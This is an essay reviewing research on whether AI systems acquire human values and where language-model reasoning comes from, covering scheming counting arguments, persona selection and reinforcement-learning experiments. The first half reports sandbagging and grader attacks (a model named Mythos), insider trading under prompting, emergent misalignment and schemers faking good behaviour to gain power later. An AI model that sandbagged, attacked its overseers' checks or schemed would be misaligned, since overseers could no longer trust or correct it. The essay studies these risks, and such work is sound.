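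Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help either. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for Mira's policy takes 1,000 bits and an instruction such as "pick the action with the highest reward" takes 20. Each crude pair consists of the policy and a short instruction or two, so it takes about 1,020 bits. No pair that fits can take much less than 1,000, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy, so the crude pairs are close to the simplest possible. The reversed version of the natural explanation is only a few bits longer than the original.

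Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the natural explanation is considerably longer than the crude ones, because it has to specify which actions are errors and how strong each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a shopper's social security number, affects what she will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person can change her mind. A learner that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length would favour the crude explanations. The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

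To choose correctly, the observer needs beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The usual assumption, that people are rational apart from random slips, rules out the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. But an observer who relies on it will mistake regular weaknesses for preferences, and would conclude that Mira prefers the lift on Fridays.

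*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers try to correct this, either by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each of the standard models of human choice before the inferred reward is wrong.

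Examining how an agent reasons may also help reveal its goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chances from how confident he seems and calls if she will probably lose. She calls either way, but an observer who could read her decision procedure could tell what she wanted, provided he knew what its variables stood for.

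Human text records what people say about their goals as well as what they choose. Mira might write "I really should have taken the stairs". Formally, writing this is another action, and it is evidence of her goal only on the assumption that people mostly mean what they say. A language model can learn that readers make this assumption, because it has to predict how they will respond to her, and it can then say correctly that Mira wanted exercise. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of knowledge, but predicting what people say about Mira's goals doesn't give the model any reason to help her achieve them.

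### From a concept of values to a goal

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described one way a system might go from knowing about human values to pursuing them. The system first learns to predict the world and then trains on feedback about what people want, roughly as language models now go through pretraining and post-training.

A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything she did. In that sense it would contain her values, but nobody could point to the part that represented them. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't guarantee a usable concept of her values. Yet real neural networks do form simple representations of things like trees, sometimes in a single neuron.

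Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters far from the tree. The position of one cell in the trunk also has effects, but noise soon swamps them. A network can't keep track of every cell, so it relies on the summary. Wentworth thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would form a simple representation of human values.

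Wentworth worried more about the feedback stage. All feedback is a proxy for what people value, since raters sometimes approve of things that are bad for people. The system might come to aim at what people value or at whatever wins approval. If it already has a concept of human values, using that concept may be the easiest way to score well. For the system to settle on that concept, the feedback has to be good enough to indicate what people value, but noisy enough that the system can't work out how raters decide. Wentworth wasn't sure any feedback meets both conditions.

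Bayes' theorem implies that a few systematic mistakes by raters might stop a system from learning what people value. Suppose the learner initially considers "aim at what people value" a million times as probable as "aim at what raters approve", and expects one rating in ten to be a random slip. A rating that rewards flattery is then about ten times as probable if approval is the target, so six such ratings would make the two goals about equally probable. Random mistakes do much less damage, because neither hypothesis predicts them.

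Developers might still find feedback that works if they try different kinds and keep the systems that seem to behave well. But this selects for systems that look right, and Wentworth expected deception, intended or not, to be the main way the plan would fail. He gave the feedback stage a 10–20% chance of success if the first stage succeeded. Multiplying this by his estimate for the first stage gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He suggested perhaps half that for the long term.

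He nevertheless thought success would be unusually valuable. An AI with a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without passing on ever larger errors, although its developers could not be sure they had succeeded.

Today's models discuss human values fluently, which makes Wentworth's first stage look more plausible, though it doesn't prove that their internal representation of those values is simple. He was pessimistic mainly because of the second stage.

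### Norms learned along with language

More recent optimists think the second stage is much easier. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn during pretraining what is good and bad, and that training on values then quickly pushes them into a "good attractor". He describes a "basin of alignment", in which a model that starts close enough to good values will settle into them. If so, developers can use one aligned model to help supervise the next. He says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced.

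Part of his evidence is a test in which a model acting as a stock trader used inside information. Instructions that strongly discouraged insider trading reduced its rate to nearly 0%, and he concludes that the model had only been doing what its bosses seemed to want. But instructions that encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100%. This supports his claim that models follow the intentions of the people who direct them, but it doesn't suggest that the model had honest trading as a goal of its own.

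Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (April 2026) is optimistic about alignment because it holds that a model must learn norms along with the meanings of words to predict what people write next. For example, a promise binds the speaker, people are expected to answer accusations, and making an excuse means admitting that there was a standard to meet. The essay suggests that these norms and meanings may be inseparable, so a system whose skill consists in applying the norms may be unable to ignore them. It therefore expects partial alignment by default, which post-training strengthens by selecting from what the model has already learned.

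The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, seems to contradict this. Cosmos Institute accepts the thesis as a claim about what is possible, but thinks it misleading about systems that learn from human text. This is a fair reply, because a claim about possible minds can't show that misalignment is likely. For the same reason, Cosmos Institute is wrong to treat the lack of catastrophes so far as evidence against applying the thesis to language models. If the thesis is true, we can't infer from a model's excellent grasp of ethics that it must have good intentions.

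The objection that predicting values doesn't require having them is harder to answer. The essay itself mentions an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well but is no saint. It replies that a model with this range has at least internalised the structure that post-training needs. That may be true, but it makes knowledge of norms only the raw material for a goal. A model that predicts business letters well has to continue a swindler's lies as well as it continues an honest clerk's refusals.

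The essay also accepts that models inherit human faults. It discusses Anthropic's report that its model Mythos apparently underperformed on purpose in an evaluation to look less suspicious, and that it tried to attack another model grading its work. Cosmos Institute interprets this as the kind of corner-cutting people do under pressure, rather than the pursuit of an alien aim. Even if that is right, the behaviour is easier to understand but not therefore safe, since people also commit fraud.

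The essay names results that would count against it. One would be that the way a prompt frames a situation has no effect on how human a base model's behaviour is. Another would be that post-training aligns a system just as easily when none of its training came from humans.

### Selecting a character

How a model behaves when it can continue a letter as either the swindler or the clerk depends on which of them it is simulating. Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

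In probabilistic terms, pretraining supplies a prior over characters, and each training example is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Suppose an example shows the Assistant slipping a security flaw into a program when the user didn't ask for one. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
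| Competent and honest | 95% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Careless | 4.9% | 5% | 51% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 10% |

Malice remains the least likely explanation, but it is about a hundred times as probable as before, and a malicious character would behave badly outside programming too. If the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps to teach a security class, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Experiments have shown that training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment, and that rewriting the prompts to ask for the insecure code prevents it.

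The theory makes several other predictions:

- Assistants will have human traits that nobody trained into them. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".
- They will also pick up stereotypes about AI. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and it continued with making paperclips, a standard goal in stories of AI takeover.
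- Text that only describes the Assistant will change its behaviour, so developers can improve it by adding stories about admirable AIs.
- Training the Assistant to say that it doesn't know its confidential instructions will make it more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't reveal them won't.
- If an assistant becomes dangerous, the causes will be familiar ones such as ambition or resentment, and the network will represent them much as it represents the same traits in people.

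These predictions are only as reliable as our knowledge of how each character behaves. Careless programmers probably write far more insecure code than malicious programmers do, so the theory could also have explained the result if training on insecure code had made models only careless. Predicting a result before an experiment would be better evidence for the theory than explaining it afterwards.

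Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in the system. In the "operating system" view, the network just runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the character. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the system for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lied.

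Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the Assistant might account for most of a language model's agency. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new agent. But networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples or characters to imitate. Large amounts of reinforcement learning might produce similar non-human agency in a language model.

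The behaviour of finished models doesn't settle whether learning systems acquire human goals without being told them. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. This is evidence against the model containing a hidden agent that pursues its own goals in every context.

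In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text, written in the user's voice, about a coin toss that would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a task the model prefers, and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's voice. This could be a sign that the network itself has goals, or the Assistant character's traits may simply have spread to other text.

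### Counting goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the more worrying possibility that an AI might behave well in training for the wrong reasons. He defines a schemer as an AI that understands how its developers train it and performs well so that it can gain power later. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so an AI that wanted to make paperclips or prove theorems would have a reason to scheme. The goals that would make an AI perform well without scheming are much more specific. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours the non-scheming goals, because far more scheming goals fit the training data.

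Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training sums perfectly. Almost all of these functions get nearly all the remaining sums wrong, yet the network learned to add.

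Belrose and Pope also cite networks that other researchers trained to fit the training data but fail on new data. Ordinary training does not find these networks, even though they lie close to the ones it does find. A learner's inductive bias matters far more than the number of bad solutions.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious consideration unless there is some reason training would not produce one. He calls this argument "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope think their objection applies equally to it.

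Their objection works against simple counting, but the comparison with arithmetic isn't exact. A network that had only memorised its sums would fail on new ones, and its developers would notice. But a schemer would pass any test that resembled its training, because passing is part of its plan. The success of neural networks on ordinary test data therefore shows that they tend to learn general rules rather than memorise, but not which of two general rules a network will learn if both work throughout training.

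Belrose and Pope also object that the argument treats a goal as a separate component, which training fills with one of many possible goals. In their view, saying that an AI has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If most small black dots in its surroundings are flies, they argue, there is no further fact about whether the frog is really after flies or dots.

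This changes the description of the problem but doesn't remove it. We can still ask what the frog will do where most of the dots are pellets, and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody knows which of a model's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

They also expect inductive bias to work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices that it could misbehave without being caught. Scheming also seems to need long chains of reasoning, which they think would be hard to fit into a single pass through the network. This argument is weaker for models that write reasoning traces, since they can work through a long chain in writing.

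A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the problem with counting with a geometry puzzle. An equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, and someone draws a random chord across the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if she picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if she picks a random point along a radius and 1/4 if she picks a random midpoint. The answer depends on how she chooses the chord. Similarly, the share of AIs that are schemers depends on whether one counts goals, programs or settings of a network's parameters, and training doesn't sample evenly from any of these.

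Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post treats counting as weak evidence that gets weaker the less the count resembles real training. A critic in the comments replies that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space one might choose. But even this critic thinks nearly all the work is figuring out how the details of training change the odds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain that systems trained with roughly today's methods would end up with preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the pair offer no theory that data could refute. The persona selection model at least gives a reason why post-training might start from recognisably human characters and not from a random point among all possible goals. It doesn't establish that training will select a good character, or that the character will still determine the system's behaviour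 as developers add more reinforcement learning. Nobody can yet calculate the inductive bias of a large language model well enough to answer either question, so researchers have to train models on examples that fit several goals and see which one the models learn.

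## Training experiments on where reasoning comes from

In a training experiment, researchers know a model's training data and can change it, so they can test where the model's reasoning came from. Early experiments used small networks and artificial problems. More recent ones use large language models, and the main dispute is over how much reinforcement learning adds to what a base model can already do.

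### Small models on artificial problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) tested BERT, an early transformer from Google, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed some facts and some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and asked whether a statement followed. The researchers worked out by hand parameters that solve every puzzle up to a certain depth, which proved that BERT could represent the correct procedure. They then trained BERT in the usual way on randomly generated puzzles. It did almost perfectly on new puzzles from the same generator, but worse on puzzles that a different generator drew from the same space of problems.

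BERT had the capacity to reason correctly and plenty of correct examples, but it learned statistical cues instead of the reasoning procedure. For example, adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer, so "yes" is more often correct when there are many rules. Counting rules is much simpler than chaining them, and training tends to favor simple shortcuts. A designer can balance the data to remove one such cue, but removing all of them is impractical.

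Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why writing out intermediate steps helps a model at all, in *Why think step by step?* Their answer is that experience is local. Farming reports discuss drought alongside harvests, and market reports discuss harvests alongside bread prices, but few texts connect drought directly to bread. A model asked how likely bread is to become expensive after a drought has little direct evidence, but it can go through the harvest:

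P(expensive bread | drought) = P(expensive | poor harvest) × P(poor harvest | drought) + P(expensive | good harvest) × P(good harvest | drought)

With invented probabilities, the answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A model that writes down a harvest and then predicts the price from it will give this answer on average over many attempts.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on artificial variables with probabilistic links. Each training example contained only variables close to one another, and the researchers then tested the models on pairs that had never appeared together. Generating the variables in between improved the models' estimates, but only when the training data had this local structure. Human writing has the same structure, so training on ordinary text might also favor reasoning in steps. Because the links were probabilistic, the experiment doesn't show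 that a model would learn deductive validity.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied inferences that a network makes without writing out any steps. The researchers trained transformers on simple facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them, and kept training long after the networks had fitted the data perfectly. Eventually the networks began to get new inferences right, a delayed improvement called grokking. They could compose new pairs of facts, such as "Ana's mother is Bea" and "Bea works at the port", to work out where Ana's mother works, but only if each fact had already featured in other inferences during training. Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, also worked for facts that had appeared only on their own.

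The difference came from how the networks stored facts. For a composition, the network looked up one fact in its early layers and the next in its later layers, so it needed a copy of the second fact in the later layers. Training did not reward making that copy for a fact that never served as a second step. For a comparison, the network could look up both facts at once. So the networks learned a general rule of composition but could apply it only to some of the facts they had stored.

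Composition is still difficult for newer models. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 47201 gives 72014, and applying G to that gives 02014. After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave them 150 problems that mixed the two in sequences of two to four steps, and no model solved any of the problems in 64 tries at each.

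### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might teach models to combine skills like these. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

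Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

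In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this kind of training to a base model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. During training, the model came to use "wait" and similar words several times more often. Many people took this as an "aha moment" in which the model had learned to stop and reconsider. If they were right, rewarding correct answers can produce a good reasoning habit that nobody demonstrated.

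Yue and colleagues (2025) challenged this interpretation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Qu recounts, they found that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the advantage often disappeared when both had many. The base model could already produce the solutions, but rarely did. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable.

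An experiment by Shao and colleagues, cited in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), supports the same view. In it, even random rewards improved some models. Random rewards can't teach a model which reasoning is correct, but they can strengthen habits it already has.

### Counting attempts

The measure behind Yue's result is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, then

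pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling *n* attempts, counting the *c* correct ones and calculating 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used this measure on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For a small model specialised in mathematics, they found 29 problems that reinforcement learning seemed to have fixed. The base model got these wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, and the trained model got them right. They then sampled 64 attempts at each of these problems from the base model.

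| Attempts allowed | Share of the 29 problems the base model solves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems at least once and was right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so these problems were well within its reach, and training had made it more reliable on them. Some problems were harder than others. If each had a 23.5% chance of success per attempt, the base model would have solved nearly 99% of them within 16 attempts, but it solved 91%.

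A high pass@k can also come from luck. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the right number on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of guessing it at least once in 64 attempts. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in a sample of the base models' successful solutions. Pass@k can also underestimate a model's ability, because a solution that never appears in 64 attempts might appear in 10,000.

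Some of the improvement that researchers credit to reinforcement learning comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Du and colleagues tested another small model, counting an answer as correct only if it was also in the required format. A short period of reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but it also raised the share of answers in the right format from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy changed much less when the graders ignored format.

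### When training adds something new

Du and colleagues then trained this model for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Formatting can't explain the increase, but this is accuracy on a single attempt, so the model could have become more reliable at producing solutions it already found occasionally. Du and colleagues also cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues report that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves.

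Qu's string experiment gives clearer evidence because it controlled the training data. After separate training on F and G, the three models went through the same reinforcement learning. Two learned nothing, since they never produced a correct sequence for training to reward. The third, Gemma-3-1B, went from no successes in 9,600 attempts on the test problems to a single-attempt accuracy of 47.6%, averaged over three runs. Its training logs later showed that before reinforcement learning it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning enough correct sequences to reward.

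The other models did better when Qu gave each one 100 worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the examples brought pass@64, the share of test problems solved within 64 attempts, to 18.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.2%. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in 64 attempts, which would hardly have changed pass@64. With 300 examples, the model's pass@64 was already 89.3% before reinforcement learning, and most of the later gain was in reliability.

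This explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. Reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills if the model occasionally produces one. If complete solutions are already common, it mostly makes them more frequent, and if they never occur, it has nothing to reinforce. Qu also tested models that had learned F but not G. These never improved unless they were first given 300 examples of complete sequences. After that, they sometimes solved problems that needed G but almost always failed to apply G on its own, so what they had learned about G was limited to the sequences in which it had appeared.

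Qu's tasks are artificial and the models are small. In mathematics there are many ways to divide a solution into skills, and it is much harder to tell whether a model has all the skills it needs.

### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a base model reason as well as one trained by reinforcement learning. Their prompt ended without a full stop, and Olmo-3-7B began half of its correct answers by adding one and starting a new paragraph, compared with 14% of its wrong answers. The next word after the break was usually "Okay".

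To find the best opening, the researchers listed the model's 20 most likely ones. They had the model solve 30 training problems 16 times with each opening, and picked the one that produced the most agreement among the final answers. This method doesn't use the correct answers. The winning opening was a full stop, a paragraph break and then "Okay". The researchers put it at the start of every answer and let the model continue.

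On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, these two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. With five random pairs of tokens instead, Olmo scored between 27% and 42%. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as reinforcement learning did.

The answers that began with "Okay" were longer, averaging 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, because other openings led to answers about twice as long as the "Okay" answers and lower accuracy than no fixed opening. Phrases about checking the work also appeared in 97% of the "Okay" answers, compared with 5% of those that began with "To".

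Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo. Wang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having one model start an answer and the other finish it.

| Who starts the answer | Who finishes it | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
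| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

In this test, almost all the benefit of reinforcement learning came from how the answer began. The trained model was barely better than the base model at continuing an answer that the base model had started.

The opening matters less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and making the base model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. The researchers then let the base model write most of each answer, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones, at about 4% of positions. This mixture scored 18.4%, compared with 14.7% when they kept the same opening but used the base model's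 preferred token at such positions. So the trained model's token choices later in the answer also improved accuracy, and fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce those choices.

With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Reinforcement learning had made the model better on a typical attempt but also less varied, so it no longer solved some problems even with many tries.

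### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Wang and colleagues tested whether "Okay" makes Olmo 3 reason better because of the model's midtraining data. The data included reasoning traces generated by another model, and they found that 83% of these traces begin with "Okay". They repeated the midtraining from the pretrained model, using a 10-billion-token sample of the data with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. In a further version, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for each version of the data.

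| Word after the paragraph break | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Okay," also replaces "Question:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

The researchers gave both models an algebra problem and started the response with "Chicken". The model trained on the original data made up a different problem, about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem correctly. In other contexts it still used "chicken" to mean a bird or a kind of food. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the full 100 billion tokens of midtraining, the model trained on the edited data had an accuracy of 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the original data.

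The last column shows that an association can also reduce accuracy. Once the model associated "Okay," with the start of short questions, it tended to write a new question instead of answering the given one when its response began with "Okay,". Its accuracy fell almost to zero, although it could still solve 40% of the problems when its response began with "Chicken".

How well an instruction works also depends partly on such associations. In another version of the data, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Telling the resulting model to "Think duck duck goose" gave 16.5% accuracy, up from 6.4% without the edit. "Think step by step" gave 14.9%. Neither instruction helped much, but the nonsensical one worked at least as well as the sensible one.

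The results show that a base model may have an ability and fail to use it because nothing in the context triggers it. They don't show that the model's reasoning is fake, because the edit changed which word sets off the reasoning, and the model still had to solve the problem afterwards. Needing such a trigger is still a serious weakness by the standards of internalisation, since a reasoner who had fully adopted a standard wouldn't need a particular word to start applying it.

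The triggers' effect doesn't come only from the synthetic traces. Only 13 of about 149,000 traces begin with "Hmm", yet it worked about as well as "Okay". "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the midtraining data, and it already improved accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model had seen those data. In ordinary writing, hesitation words often come before someone thinks a problem through, and the model may have learned the connection from such writing.

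The same openings affect how the base model responds to dangerous requests. With "I'm sorry", it refused harmful requests but also many harmless ones, such as how to stop a Python program. With the paragraph break and "Okay", it considered each request first and gave a harmful response to only 0.2% of the unsafe ones. That figure rose to 42.4% when the response began with "Okay," and no paragraph break, so punctuation can affect whether a base model acts on a value as well as whether it reasons.

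These results have limits. Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The midtraining experiments used only two models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Both learn from synthetic traces that repeat the same openings thousands of times, which probably makes the effect unusually strong. The comparisons with reinforcement learning cover only training that starts from a base model, whereas most commercial models go through several other stages before reinforcement learning.

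### Where "wait" comes from

If rewards alone had taught R1-Zero to reconsider its work, reinforcement learning should have the same effect on other models. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints. They counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least once in 20,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Typical rate per 1,000 tokens |
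|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training from a base model that uses it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the top row started from nine base models in the Qwen and Mistral families. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the models still hardly ever wrote "wait". In one of those 17, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the base model's low score was partly due to the prompt format. The trained model wrote "wait" only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. No other expression of doubt, such as "hold on" or "let me check", took its place.

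The published checkpoints of Olmo 3 show when the model began to use "wait" often. It used the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, when about nine in ten uses began a sentence. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12. This last stage amplified a habit from midtraining, but someone who had seen only this stage would think that it had taught the model to reconsider.

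The one exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Afterwards it wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences that corrected an earlier step. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen's developers say they raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining. The developers don't say whether this data included reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues found a similar increase with the same base model, which wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer on AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 5.7 times afterwards. This makes a latent habit more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the pretraining data included reasoning traces.

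Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions full of sentences beginning with "Wait", then trained it with their own version of GRPO. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. It also disappeared in a control with a longer limit on answers, so the length limit alone doesn't explain the change.

Olmo 3 learned the word "wait" from demonstrations, but it used the word for a purpose. The researchers gave the model the first part of a solution, sometimes with a deliberate arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the mistakes and 19.9% of the correct steps. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model had become better at noticing mistakes but also slightly more prone to false alarms.

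Word counts measure reflection imperfectly, since a model can go back over its work without writing "wait". The comparison between models is also observational, and the models differ in many ways besides their exposure to reasoning traces. Even so, the results make R1-Zero's "aha moment" poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates reflection without a measure of how often its base model already reflected.

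### Demonstrations and ordinary text

Together, the experiments on Olmo 3 suggest that much of its step-by-step reasoning comes from deliberate demonstrations. Kou and colleagues measured its accuracy on MATH-500 at 0.1% after pretraining and 35.7% after midtraining. Some of the increase may come from learning to present answers properly, and some from the mathematics that developers added alongside the traces. But "chicken" could trigger reasoning only because the traces had paired an opening with long, careful solutions thousands of times.

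The same is probably true of many current models. SmolLM3 and Xiaomi's MiMo already use "wait" frequently as base models, and their developers include reasoning data in pretraining. All four base models that Kou and colleagues tested from the newer Qwen3.5 family also use "wait". As with Olmo 3, nobody can assume that these base models learned the standards of good reasoning from ordinary human writing alone.

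*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) makes a case for the opposite view, that ordinary text teaches models to reason and demonstrations only bring this out. The study used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected the probability of a particular answer. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematical questions, they usually didn't, and instead showed how to solve problems of the same kind, for example with a formula or code. The models seemed to have learned methods from these documents that they could apply to new numbers.

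This is good evidence against the idea that models only look up memorised answers, but weaker evidence that they learn to reason without being shown how. A textbook solution is also a demonstration, even though its author wrote it for students rather than a language model. Influence functions also only estimate what would happen if the training data were different. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the data and retraining the model.

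Earlier results are stronger evidence that reasoning comes from ordinary text. In 2022, before developers routinely added synthetic reasoning traces to training data, Wei and colleagues got large language models to solve problems in steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. A few examples can't teach a model arithmetic or logic, so the models must have learned most of what they needed during training. The effect of "Okay" at the end of Olmo 3's pretraining also fits this view. Reinforcement learning also produces large gains in models that never write "wait", so this style of reasoning isn't necessary, although most of those models are from the Qwen family, whose training data are not public.

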